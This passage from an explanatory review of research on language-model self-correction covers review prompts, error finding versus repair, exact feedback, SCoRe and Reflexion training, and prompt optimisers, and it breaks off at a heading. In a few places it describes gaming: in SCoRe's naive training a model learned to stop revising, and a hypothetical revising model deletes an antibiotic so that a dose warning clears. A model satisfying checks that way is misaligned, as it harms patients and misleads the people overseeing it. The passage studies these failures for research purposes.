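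Zhang varied the wording more systematically. Eleven models reviewed the same first answers to yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) under five prompts, which ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five. The neutral prompt, which told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, did the least harm. The prompts that encouraged switching turned more right answers into wrong ones and corrected too few wrong ones to compensate.

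On yes-or-no questions, any change turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so review improves accuracy only if more than half of the answers it changes were wrong. A model that starts at 85% accuracy has to be selective about what it changes, because most of its answers are already right. In Zhang's wider comparison of open-weight models, review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of whether correlations support a causal claim.

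A prompt can also be so cautious that the review corrects nothing. Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to keep its GSM8K answer unless it could name a concrete error, and the program kept the original answer when the reply was unclear. The same 533 answers were right before and after the review, so the second call used compute without improving accuracy.

Reflexion's prompt tells the model that it was unsuccessful and asks for a diagnosis, even when a developer runs it without a real signal of failure. This makes sense after a failed test, as its designers intended. In CorrectBench, the version of Reflexion without tools lost 18.8 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on CommonSenseQA. Tie and colleagues attribute this to weaker models getting stuck without the tools that the method expects. The prompt could also have contributed by wrongly telling the model that it had failed.

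### Deciding when to review and when to stop

Without the answer key, an agent needs a substitute for oracle stopping. The simplest, which Zhan and colleagues used, is to stop when the model rates its own answer as satisfactory. This protects right answers only to the extent that the model can identify them, and it equally protects wrong answers that the model rates as satisfactory.

Zhang instead used a small statistical model to predict whether a review would help, based on signals from the first answer such as the language model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the answers chosen by this selector raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on the causal questions, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the selector blocked the helpful revisions and left accuracy at 56.1%. The selector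 also has to be trained on questions with known answers, and Zhang regards these results as exploratory.

A fixed limit on review rounds avoids some of the harm from later rounds. *SciΠvot* (2026) is the clearest recent example. It tests decisions that the head of a research project would make at turning points in automated research agents' work. Five recent models chose a course of action and then reconsidered it twice. They weren't told whether they had been right, but they could read more of the project's files, so this is not a pure case of intrinsic self-correction.

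| | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

These figures imply about 2,500 answers. The correction rate fell from about 28% in the first review to 19% in the second, while the regression rate changed little, from 31% to 28%. One model, listed as Terra, rose from 29.2% to 52.0%, then fell to 42.7%. In one case, Claude Opus first chose a larger model for the project, then questioned how the project scored its results and switched to the correct plan. On the second review, it returned to its original choice because of an assumption that the project's code contradicted. Stopping after the first revision would have worked better here, but the developer would have had to know that in advance.

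### Models that already check their work while reasoning

Most of the models in the early experiments answered more or less directly. Newer reasoning models write out long workings first, and these often include checks and second attempts. Developers train them to do this, and that training is close to the fine-tuning that Kamoi and colleagues named as a condition for success. When a model has already checked its answer in its workings, a separate review repeats that step.

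The added benefit is usually small. Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested, gained about a point on each of the two multiple-choice sets. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a second pass over school questions lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.78% to 96.36% and GPT-5.2's from 84.21% to 83.14%, averaged over five runs. GPT-5-mini's drop could be chance, but GPT-5.2's probably isn't. The spread between runs also roughly doubled for both models, which is a separate drawback for an agent that should give the same result each time.

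Some reasoning models do become more accurate when they review their own answers. Zhang reports that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 1,049 to 1,135 correct answers on GSM8K and changed only 4.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, by contrast, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones. Its first attempt hit the length limit on 650 of the 1,319 problems, so the review partly served to provide more room for reasoning, which a fair test would have given the first attempt too.

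*AhaPro* (2026) studied models' built-in checks using Chinese picture puzzles, in which images stand for the parts of a phrase. It compared the first answer that each model favoured and then checked in its written reasoning with the model's final answer. On 161 puzzles, checking raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Plus from 31.7% to 36.6% and that of Qwen 3.8 Max from 50.3% to 55.9%. But on the 68 puzzles where both had first favoured a wrong answer, they corrected only 4 and 10 respectively. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 wrong first choices, leaving aside one change between near-identical phrases, and had no net gain.

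Picture puzzles may be a hard case, since more reasoning can't help a model that has misread the image. Still, the low correction rates suggest that checking an answer during reasoning has some of the same weakness as reviewing it separately. More reasoning didn't reliably help in *SciΠvot* either. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest improved four models' scores, but a fifth model, Sol, fell from 36.1% to 29.2%.

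How much a model checks its work during its first attempt may explain why two strong models respond differently to the same instruction. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs and then reviewed their own drafts, with opposite outcomes. The paper attributes this to Claude having already caught most of the errors that a reader of the code could find, while GPT-5.5 had left more of them for the second pass. Claude spent longer on its first drafts (86 seconds per task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5), although time is only a rough sign of checking. The reviews also broke some working programs. In one, the model removed a range check that protected an unusual case. Running the program on that case could have exposed the mistake.

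## Experiments that separate finding an error from repairing it

Comparing accuracy before and after an unaided review shows whether revision failed, but not why. The model may have missed the error, or it may have received a correct report of the error and still written a wrong answer. In the invented antibiotic case, a model that rereads "give 1,200 mg every 12 hours" and approves it has missed the error. If pharmacy software then reports that 12 hours is too short for this patient's kidneys, and the model halves the dose but keeps the interval, it has failed to act on correct feedback. A hospital needs to know which failure is occurring, because better checking would fix only the first.

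### Locating the first wrong step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test finding errors and correcting them separately, on models that are now long out of date. Google's PaLM 2 solved five kinds of puzzle step by step, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly on where it was. In one solution, for example, the fourth step leaves the word "hypochlorite" out of the list.

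Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got no more than about 15%. When the models reasoned about each step in turn, they reported errors in mistake-free solutions much more often. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra call is another chance for the model to report an error that isn't there.

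For the repair test, a program deleted the first wrong step and had PaLM 2 write a different one and continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, this fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the program deleted a step at random. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, since a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. For the puzzle about swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

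The title's "can correct them" overstates the result, because on every puzzle more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the exact location of the mistake was known. PaLM 2 also received no comments on its work; the program just made it try again from a chosen point. The experiment shows that knowing where to retry is valuable, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can use a written criticism.

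A small model trained to find mistakes did better than prompting the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, even though it was tested on each puzzle after training only on the others. Its accuracy was 6% to 38%, well below the 60% to 70% that the repair procedure seemed to need. A later paper, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), reports that models had trouble locating the first error in students' solutions even when given a correct solution.

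### A strong model with only 30 errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that stronger models were worse at repairing their own mistakes. Three models each answered the same 500 school mathematics problems. In separate tests, each model then judged whether its wrong solutions were correct, tried to correct them unaided, and tried again with a hint about where the error was, taken from its own attempt to locate it.

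| | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Corrected unaided | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

The difference between DeepSeek's 16.7% correction rate and GPT-3.5's 26.8%, which the paper calls a paradox, could be due to chance. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so three more corrections would have closed the gap. GPT-3.5's 95% interval (20% to 34%) lies within DeepSeek's (6% to 35%). If both models had the same true correction rate, a difference this large would appear roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could also matter. If 1% of the 500 keyed answers were wrong, they could account for five of DeepSeek's 30 errors, which no revision could have fixed.

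The proposed explanation is still plausible. A strong model gets the easy problems right the first time, so its remaining errors may be misreadings of the question rather than arithmetic slips. In the paper's classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were miscalculations, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. However, each model classified its own errors, and DeepSeek's published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 30, so the classification may have covered only some of those errors.

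The detection figures are also hard to interpret, because the models judged only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% could therefore reflect either good judgement or a tendency to label solutions wrong, and Claude's 10.1% could reflect a tendency to label them correct.

One result doesn't depend on that. Claude flagged 15 of its wrong solutions but corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 that it had approved in the other test. It probably solved those problems again without identifying any particular mistake. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which approves its answer would leave it unchanged in a revision.

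The hints lowered the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude. According to the abstract, they hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without. The two results are compatible because Tyen and colleagues had used true locations, which help the model, whereas a wrong location can send it to a step that needed no repair.

### The same mistake under a different author's name

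Chat software labels every message in a prompt with its source, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label affects how often a model points out an error. They took a model's reasoning on a problem and inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as one of the model's own thoughts. They kept only the problems where the model then continued without correcting it.

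The model was then told to audit the reasoning. In one condition, the false statement appeared only in the model's thoughts. In the others, the same statement also appeared, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

Llama 3.3 70B pointed out the false arithmetic in none of 30 problems when the error appeared only as the model's own thought, but in 26 when a copy appeared as a memory entry. For Qwen2.5 72B, the same change raised the number from 5 to 21. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the best label significantly raised the rate at which models pointed out the error in ten, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

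Repetition alone doesn't explain this. When Chen and colleagues placed the second copy of the statement among Qwen's own thoughts, the rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Putting the copy in brackets or other neutral markers raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, and the memory label added another 30. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 5 in 30 to 1 in 30.

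However, the labels did not reliably change the accuracy of the final answers. Accuracy changed by up to 17 points in either direction, but no change was statistically significant with 30 problems per test. The models had often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Relabelling therefore helps mainly when a person or a later step of the agent needs to know that an earlier statement was false.

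The errors were planted, and the problems were chosen because the model had ignored the errors in them, so the results don't show how often models overlook their own natural mistakes. Models trained to reason at length also had less to gain. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already flagged 77% of the errors without a new label, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of them in a small check.

The label also affects whether a model accepts a false statement. On problems it had already solved, Qwen adopted a false statement 83% of the time when it was presented as the model's own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it was presented as coming from an outside source. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised the 3.3% rate to 70%. An agent whose standing prompt contains such a sentence could lose the benefit of the outside label.

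Similar behaviour appears in longer conversations. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into 968 dialogues in which an assistant calls tools, covering 88 tools in ten domains. The 12 models they tested reliably identified users' errors but had difficulty with the assistant's. Performance also fell sharply when the models had to detect and repair their own earlier tool calls instead of criticising someone else's dialogue. Users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes, so this comparison is less controlled than the relabelling experiment, but the tasks are much closer to what agents do.

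An agent can use this by sending a draft to a reviewer in a separate call, as RadCouncil does. But a new label can't correct a reviewer's wrong assumptions, such as the one that led RadCouncil's reviewer to accept "unchanged".

### How much a correct report helps

Comparing revisions with and without a description of the problem gives a rough idea of how many failures come from not finding it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes such a test on 2,000 deliberately corrupted answers. A small model resolved the problem in 42.7% of cases without feedback and 77.9% with it. Out of every 100 cases, then, the model failed on about 57 without feedback and resolved about 35 of those with it. The other 22 remained unresolved even with a description of the problem.

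A larger model resolved 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with it, leaving about 4% unresolved. On 1,000 more natural cases, the share still unresolved after feedback was higher, at 47% for the small model and 11% for the large one. Models therefore fail both at finding errors and at repairing them, but repair failures become much less common as models improve.

A user's comment can be vague or incomplete, however, so some of those remaining failures may be the feedback's fault. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that possibility by using requirements that a program can check exactly. They gave 19 models 480 writing tasks of each of three types:

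- exact length, where the text must have a set number of words and include certain words or phrases
- word placement, where given words must appear, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence
- sentence rules, where the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length range

After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation. For a length task, it gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times, and the loop ended as soon as a draft passed. Stopping at that point protects correct drafts, as oracle stopping does, but it is also possible in real use because the request contains the rules.

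Average success over the three types ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Revision's contribution to this success is clearest in the exact-length tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by each stage.

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
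| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Nearly all models failed nearly all of these tasks on the first draft, so the differences after eight revisions come from how the models used the reports. For the two best models, exact feedback almost guaranteed success, despite the paper's title. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large.

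### Same draft, same report, different result

Jiang, Liu and colleagues had different models revise identical drafts on 240 exact-length tasks, to test whether some models did better only because their own first drafts were easier to fix. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded on 76.2%, Gemma 2 9B on 33.8%, Qwen3 14B on 17.1% and GLM-4 9B on 12.9%. Llama succeeded on even more of the other models' drafts (81% to 85%), while those models succeeded on only 8% to 25% of the same drafts. The quality of the first draft therefore can't account for Llama's lead.

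A further experiment tested single edits to fixed texts, varying only the number of words that the report told the model to add or remove. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, though it sometimes overshot so far that the error grew. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time, and in half of all cases its new text had exactly as many words as the old one, even though the instruction was correct and complete.

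Most failed runs repeated a complete earlier draft exactly. This happened in 85% of failures on exact length, 79% on word placement and 90% on sentence rules. Many of these runs ended with the same draft three times in a row or with a short cycle of drafts. Among exact-length runs still failing after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the draft was from its target.

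Such runs seldom succeeded with more revisions. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, and 10 of those were by Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the others ran out of room in the prompt.

Deleting the earlier conversation helped a little. For 120 of GLM-4's repeating exact-length runs, the researchers kept the current draft and report but removed everything before them. The next draft was then 49 percentage points more likely to be new, but final success rose only from 3.3% to 8.3%. For 83 of Llama's runs, success rose from 10.8% to 21.7%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely. A program can detect a repeated draft without knowing the right answer, so handing the case to a person or another model at that point seems more sensible than running more rounds.

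### Critiques that draw on the correct answer

Word counts are an unusual target, and most feedback is written criticism. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use criticism from a critic that knows the answer. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, then wrote a critique. A program masked the answer if the critique revealed it. The model had up to ten more tries, with all its earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt.

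Because the feedback came from an oracle, accuracy could only rise. It rose quickly over the first two to four tries, then more slowly. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

Giving models detailed critiques helped much more than telling them only that their answer was wrong. With critiques, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher, respectively.

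The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that Claude 3.7 still made at the end. Depending on the dataset and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to resistance to clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels. But the highest percentages come from the datasets with the fewest remaining errors. One pair of GPQA figures, 85.7% and 14.3%, matches a six-to-one split of just seven errors.

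"Resistance" also covers different problems. On an invented form of multiplication, no model got more than 20% right after ten tries. A model that can't do the calculation may understand the critique and still fail. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. They could have solved every one of those questions within the allowed tries by crossing off rejected options, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these failures.

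The faulty critiques are a reason to prefer exact checks where they exist. On two of the four datasets in this analysis, o4-mini attributed 25% to 31% of the remaining errors to faulty critiques, even though the critic had seen the answer. In the word-count experiments, the feedback was always correct, but many models still repeated themselves.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found no link between a model's initial confidence and its failure to improve. Accuracy rose when the program drew 25 answers and discarded those already tried, but it did not reach the target. Different models got stuck on different questions, which suggests that passing a question to a second model when the first is stuck might help more than another critique.

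### Training a model to revise

All of these experiments used models as released, without further training. Another approach is to train the model to revise its own answers, so that it can do so without outside feedback when in use.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the SCoRe method. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. SCoRe scores pairs of attempts at the same problem and uses the correct answers only during training.

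A simpler version of this training had failed. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only a correct second attempt, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore works in two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that there are still errors to correct. The second rewards both attempts, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

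The experiment tested a trained version of Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The table converts the published results, given as shares of all problems, into correction and regression rates.

| | Right before review | Right after review | Correction rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

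Review lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4, which gives the reported gain of 15.6 points. Most of this gain came from better judgement of when there was nothing to fix. Review turned about 79 right answers wrong in the original model and about 7 in the trained one, while the number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29.

Some of the benefit would have come from any training on these problems. A version trained to give single answers scored 61.8% without a review, 2.6 points below the best final score with SCoRe. With 32 model calls per problem, a vote among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. SCoRe trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

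Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MedReflect*, used a different kind of training for medical questions, fine-tuning models to imitate written examples. (This is not the Huang team that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.) Each example contains a wrong piece of reasoning, a question about the knowledge it lacked, an answer to that question and a corrected version of the reasoning. A language model wrote the examples from exam questions and online consultations, and a program kept only those in which the reflection led to the known correct answer in at least 80% of repeated trials.

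After training on 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5 7B's score on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, rose from 57.0% to 75.5%. A version trained on the same examples without the reflective question and answer scored only 57.3%. This is strong evidence that the content of the reflections mattered. However, the comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the control was trained in an odd way: it had to learn to go straight from a mistake to its correction.

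The gain was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.7% to 64.9% on MedQA and from 75.2% to 75.3% on PubMedQA. MedReflect also doesn't report correction and regression rates. The trained model writes its first idea, the reflection and the final answer in one pass, so part of the improvement could come from reasoning longer before answering. In the training examples, the reflections use only information already in the model, so this training can't supply a missing fact such as the hospital's kidney threshold.

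### What word counts can show about clinical judgement

A program can check some clinical requirements, such as dose limits and drug allergies, just as it can check the rules in the word-count experiments. Those experiments show that a model may fail to act on even a complete and correct error report, and that models differ greatly in how often this happens. A hospital should therefore measure how its own model responds to its software's warnings.

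The experiment's success rates don't transfer to medicine. Language models process text in fragments that don't match words, which makes counting words awkward. A model that can't add exactly six words may have no difficulty changing 12 hours to 24. A model that reached 99% on length also wouldn't necessarily choose the right drug, because the experiment defined success only as following the rules.

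Jiang, Liu and colleagues note that their tests don't cover subjective goals, incomplete feedback or changing circumstances, all of which are common on a ward. They didn't measure whether revised texts kept their meaning, but a supplementary check gives some cause for concern. Llama 3.1 70B met the requirements on 88.1% of the exact-length tasks, but on only 42.1% when the researchers also required that an automatic measure of contradictions between neighbouring sentences not rise. The drop probably overstates the damage, because the measure is imperfect and any small rise counted as a failure.

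When a model revises a prescription, the easier ways to satisfy a rule can harm the patient. If the model deletes the antibiotic from the order, the warning about kidney function disappears and the loop stops because the draft has passed. A pharmacist would ask what was now treating the infection, but SEMPA's critic rewarded similar omissions.

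## Methods that turn past failures into lasting instructions, and their developers' results

An agent may correct an order when pharmacy software warns that a 12-hour dosing interval is too short, then make the same mistake for the next patient because nothing in the loop stores the correction. Several methods address this by having a model write down a lesson after a failure for later calls to read. Reflexion keeps the lesson for further attempts at the same task, while prompt optimisers put it in the standing instructions, where it affects every later case.

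### Reflexion: another attempt, with notes

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. An actor, which is a language model with a prompt, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a fixed rule, a set of tests or another model call.
3. If the attempt failed, a further model call reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
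4. The program saves the reflection in a memory that usually holds the last one to three, and the actor reads them before trying again.

One printed example comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it finds both objects on desk 1, takes the mug, then goes to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

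The agent still picked up the mug first, so the useful part of that reflection was the lamp's location. The location helped only because the program had put everything in the room back in its place. A hospital can't undo a wrong dose that way, so this kind of learning suits tasks that an agent can safely fail and restart.

The table shows the main results and where the success signal came from. The agents used GPT-3 for the household tasks and GPT-4 for the others.

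| Task | Success signal | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (134) | The simulator, plus a rule for spotting stuck attempts | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, with Wikipedia search (100) | Match with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python programs | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python programs | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |

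The household result has the best control, a baseline agent that also restarted after each failure but didn't write a reflection. The simulator signalled when a task was complete, and a hand-written rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while Reflexion kept solving more tasks over 12 attempts and finished 130 of the 134. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the 22-point difference.

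On HotpotQA, a program checked the agent's answers against the correct ones, and the agent retried only the questions marked wrong. Its retries therefore depended on the correct answers, although Shinn and colleagues write that the agent improved without access to them. The check required an exact match, so some of the gain may have come from rewording answers that were already right.

The reflections seem to have added something beyond this signal. Baseline agents that retried their failed questions without reflecting fixed none of them. In a version with the relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, reflections added 8 points (about eight questions out of 100) over only showing the agent its previous attempt.

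For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and revised its program until it passed them. This signal is available in real use, but its reliability depends on the quality of the tests. Of the programs that passed the model's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16% on MBPP, and the loop submitted these without further revision. The tests also rejected correct programs. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed them were right. Shinn and colleagues consider this the less serious kind of mistake, because the agent may notice that the test is at fault and keep its program. Reflexion lowered accuracy on MBPP by 3 percentage points.

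A small experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 30 in a single pass. With reflections but no tests, it solved 26, which Shinn and colleagues attribute to harmful edits by an agent that couldn't tell when its program was already right. It solved 30 with tests but no reflections, and 34 with both. The results fit the idea that a model needs both a signal of whether it succeeded and an explanation of what went wrong, but no score differs from the single-pass result by more than four problems, which could be chance.

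Reflexion also failed in some tests. On 100 simulated shopping requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts, and its reflections weren't helpful. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

### Reflecting only on questions known to be wrong

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested reflection on a larger scale. Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten sets covering subjects such as law, mathematics and medicine. For each wrong answer, the model was given the question, its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a reflection. A program then blanked out the correct option throughout the reflection, and the model answered the question again with the reflection in its prompt.

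Renze and Guven compared several kinds of reflection, from a list of keywords to a full worked solution. In a "retry" condition, the model learned only that its answer had been wrong. Every condition raised every model's score, and the more informative reflections helped most. They conclude that agents can significantly improve their problem-solving through self-reflection.

The scoring allowed no other outcome than a gain or no change. The models retried only their wrong answers, and the new score was

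(answers right at first + wrong answers fixed on the retry) ÷ all questions

No right answer could become wrong, so the regression rate was zero by design. The significance test has the same problem. Renze and Guven used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that improved, b, with the number that got worse, c:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

With c fixed at zero, this equals b. Any condition that fixed 11 questions out of 1,000 would therefore pass the reported threshold of p < 0.001. Guessing would be enough to do this, as with oracle stopping. If a model got 200 of the 1,000 questions wrong and each had four options, picking randomly from the three remaining options would fix about 67 and raise the score from 80% to 86.7%.

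Most of the benefit of telling the model "your answer was wrong" comes from having an answer key to determine when to send that message. In normal use, nobody knows which 200 answers are wrong. If the agent sent the message after all 1,000 answers, and the model changed its answer every time, it would fix the same 67 and lose all 800 right answers. A real model would sometimes keep its answer, but accuracy would improve only if it changed fewer than 67 of the 800 right answers, or about 8%.

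The written reflections also depended on the answer key. Renze and Guven acknowledge that explanations and worked solutions leak information about the correct answer even with the option itself blanked out. A model that has read "24 hours" can write a reflection about checking kidney function without having recognised the problem. The experiment shows that models can use a good hint, and that a detailed hint is better than a vague one, but not that they can produce such hints unaided.

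It also tested each reflection on the question that prompted it. Renze and Guven note that an agent in real use would need to store its reflections and retrieve them for problems that are similar but not identical. Prompt optimisers are designed for that harder task. They can legitimately use an answer key because they learn from old cases and are then applied to new ones.

### Two early prompt optimisers

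*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that starts from a prompt's mistakes. A program runs the prompt on 64 sample cases, collects the errors in groups of four and has a model list reasons why the prompt could have caused them. The model then edits the prompt to address each reason and writes some paraphrases of the result. The program scores these candidates on sample cases, keeps the best four and repeats.

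Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech, lies, sarcasm and attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. After six rounds, its prompts scored on average 15.3% higher than the originals, which engineers had written in one quick pass. This number is probably up to about 3 points too high because they report the best score among the final four prompts on 150 test cases, a selection effect known as the winner's curse.

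Repeating the process contributed only part of the gain. A single large round of candidate prompts, using the same number of model calls, scored 0.80, 0.63 and 0.87 on three tasks, compared with 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88 for the full search. Test scores peaked after about three rounds. One edit printed in the paper was too narrow. When the model missed a message about child grooming while checking for attacks on safety rules, the rewritten prompt told it to look for messages about child grooming instead of attacks in general.

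OPRO uses scores instead of criticism. In the version tested in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model sees the 20 best instructions so far, each with its accuracy, and three sample problems. It then writes eight new instructions meant to score higher. The program scores these on sample problems, updates the list and repeats the cycle, by default for 200 steps.

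OPRO's best-known instruction for the GSM8K school mathematics problems was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% with it, compared with 71.8% with the standard "Let's think step by step." Writing instructions over several steps clearly worked better than writing them all at once. When the model wrote 50 instructions at once, none did better on the sample problems than the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test set. After five steps of eight instructions each, OPRO had found one that scored 76.3%.

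The winning instruction contains no information about mathematics, so it must work by triggering behaviour this particular model already has. Such effects are hard to predict. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but an instruction combining them scored 49.4%. For another model, text-bison, the best instruction OPRO found beat the best standard one by only 3 points.

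Yang and colleagues didn't use a validation set by default, and accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the sample problems than on the test set. They also tried showing the model problems that earlier instructions had failed on, instead of random ones, but this made little difference. They suggest that the failed cases alone didn't reveal the cause of the error. A later optimiser, GEPA, supplies much more information about each failure.

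### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser for systems that may make several model calls, each with its own prompt. For example, one call might write a search query and the next summarise the results. The developer supplies a seed prompt for each call, a set of cases with a scoring program, and a maximum number of runs. Each run puts one case through the whole system and scores the result.

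GEPA first divides the cases into feedback cases, which the reflector may read, and a validation set. It scores the seed prompt on every validation case and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an existing prompt to improve.
2. Run the system with that prompt on three feedback cases, and record the reasoning, tool calls and outputs, which together form a trace.
3. Add written feedback from the scoring program. For a search task, this lists the relevant documents that the system failed to find.
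4. Have the reflector read the current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and write a new prompt. Its instructions are to include any specialised facts about the task and any strategy that seems to work generally.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three cases, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
6. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

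The check in step 5 takes little compute, but it is weak. If the old and new prompts each had an independent 60% chance of success on every case, the new prompt would still score higher on three cases about a third of the time. The reflector has also just read those cases, so it can write hints that help with them but with few others. The validation set is a stronger test. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), which applies GEPA to clinical text, explains that the reflector never sees the validation cases.

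### Which prompts survive

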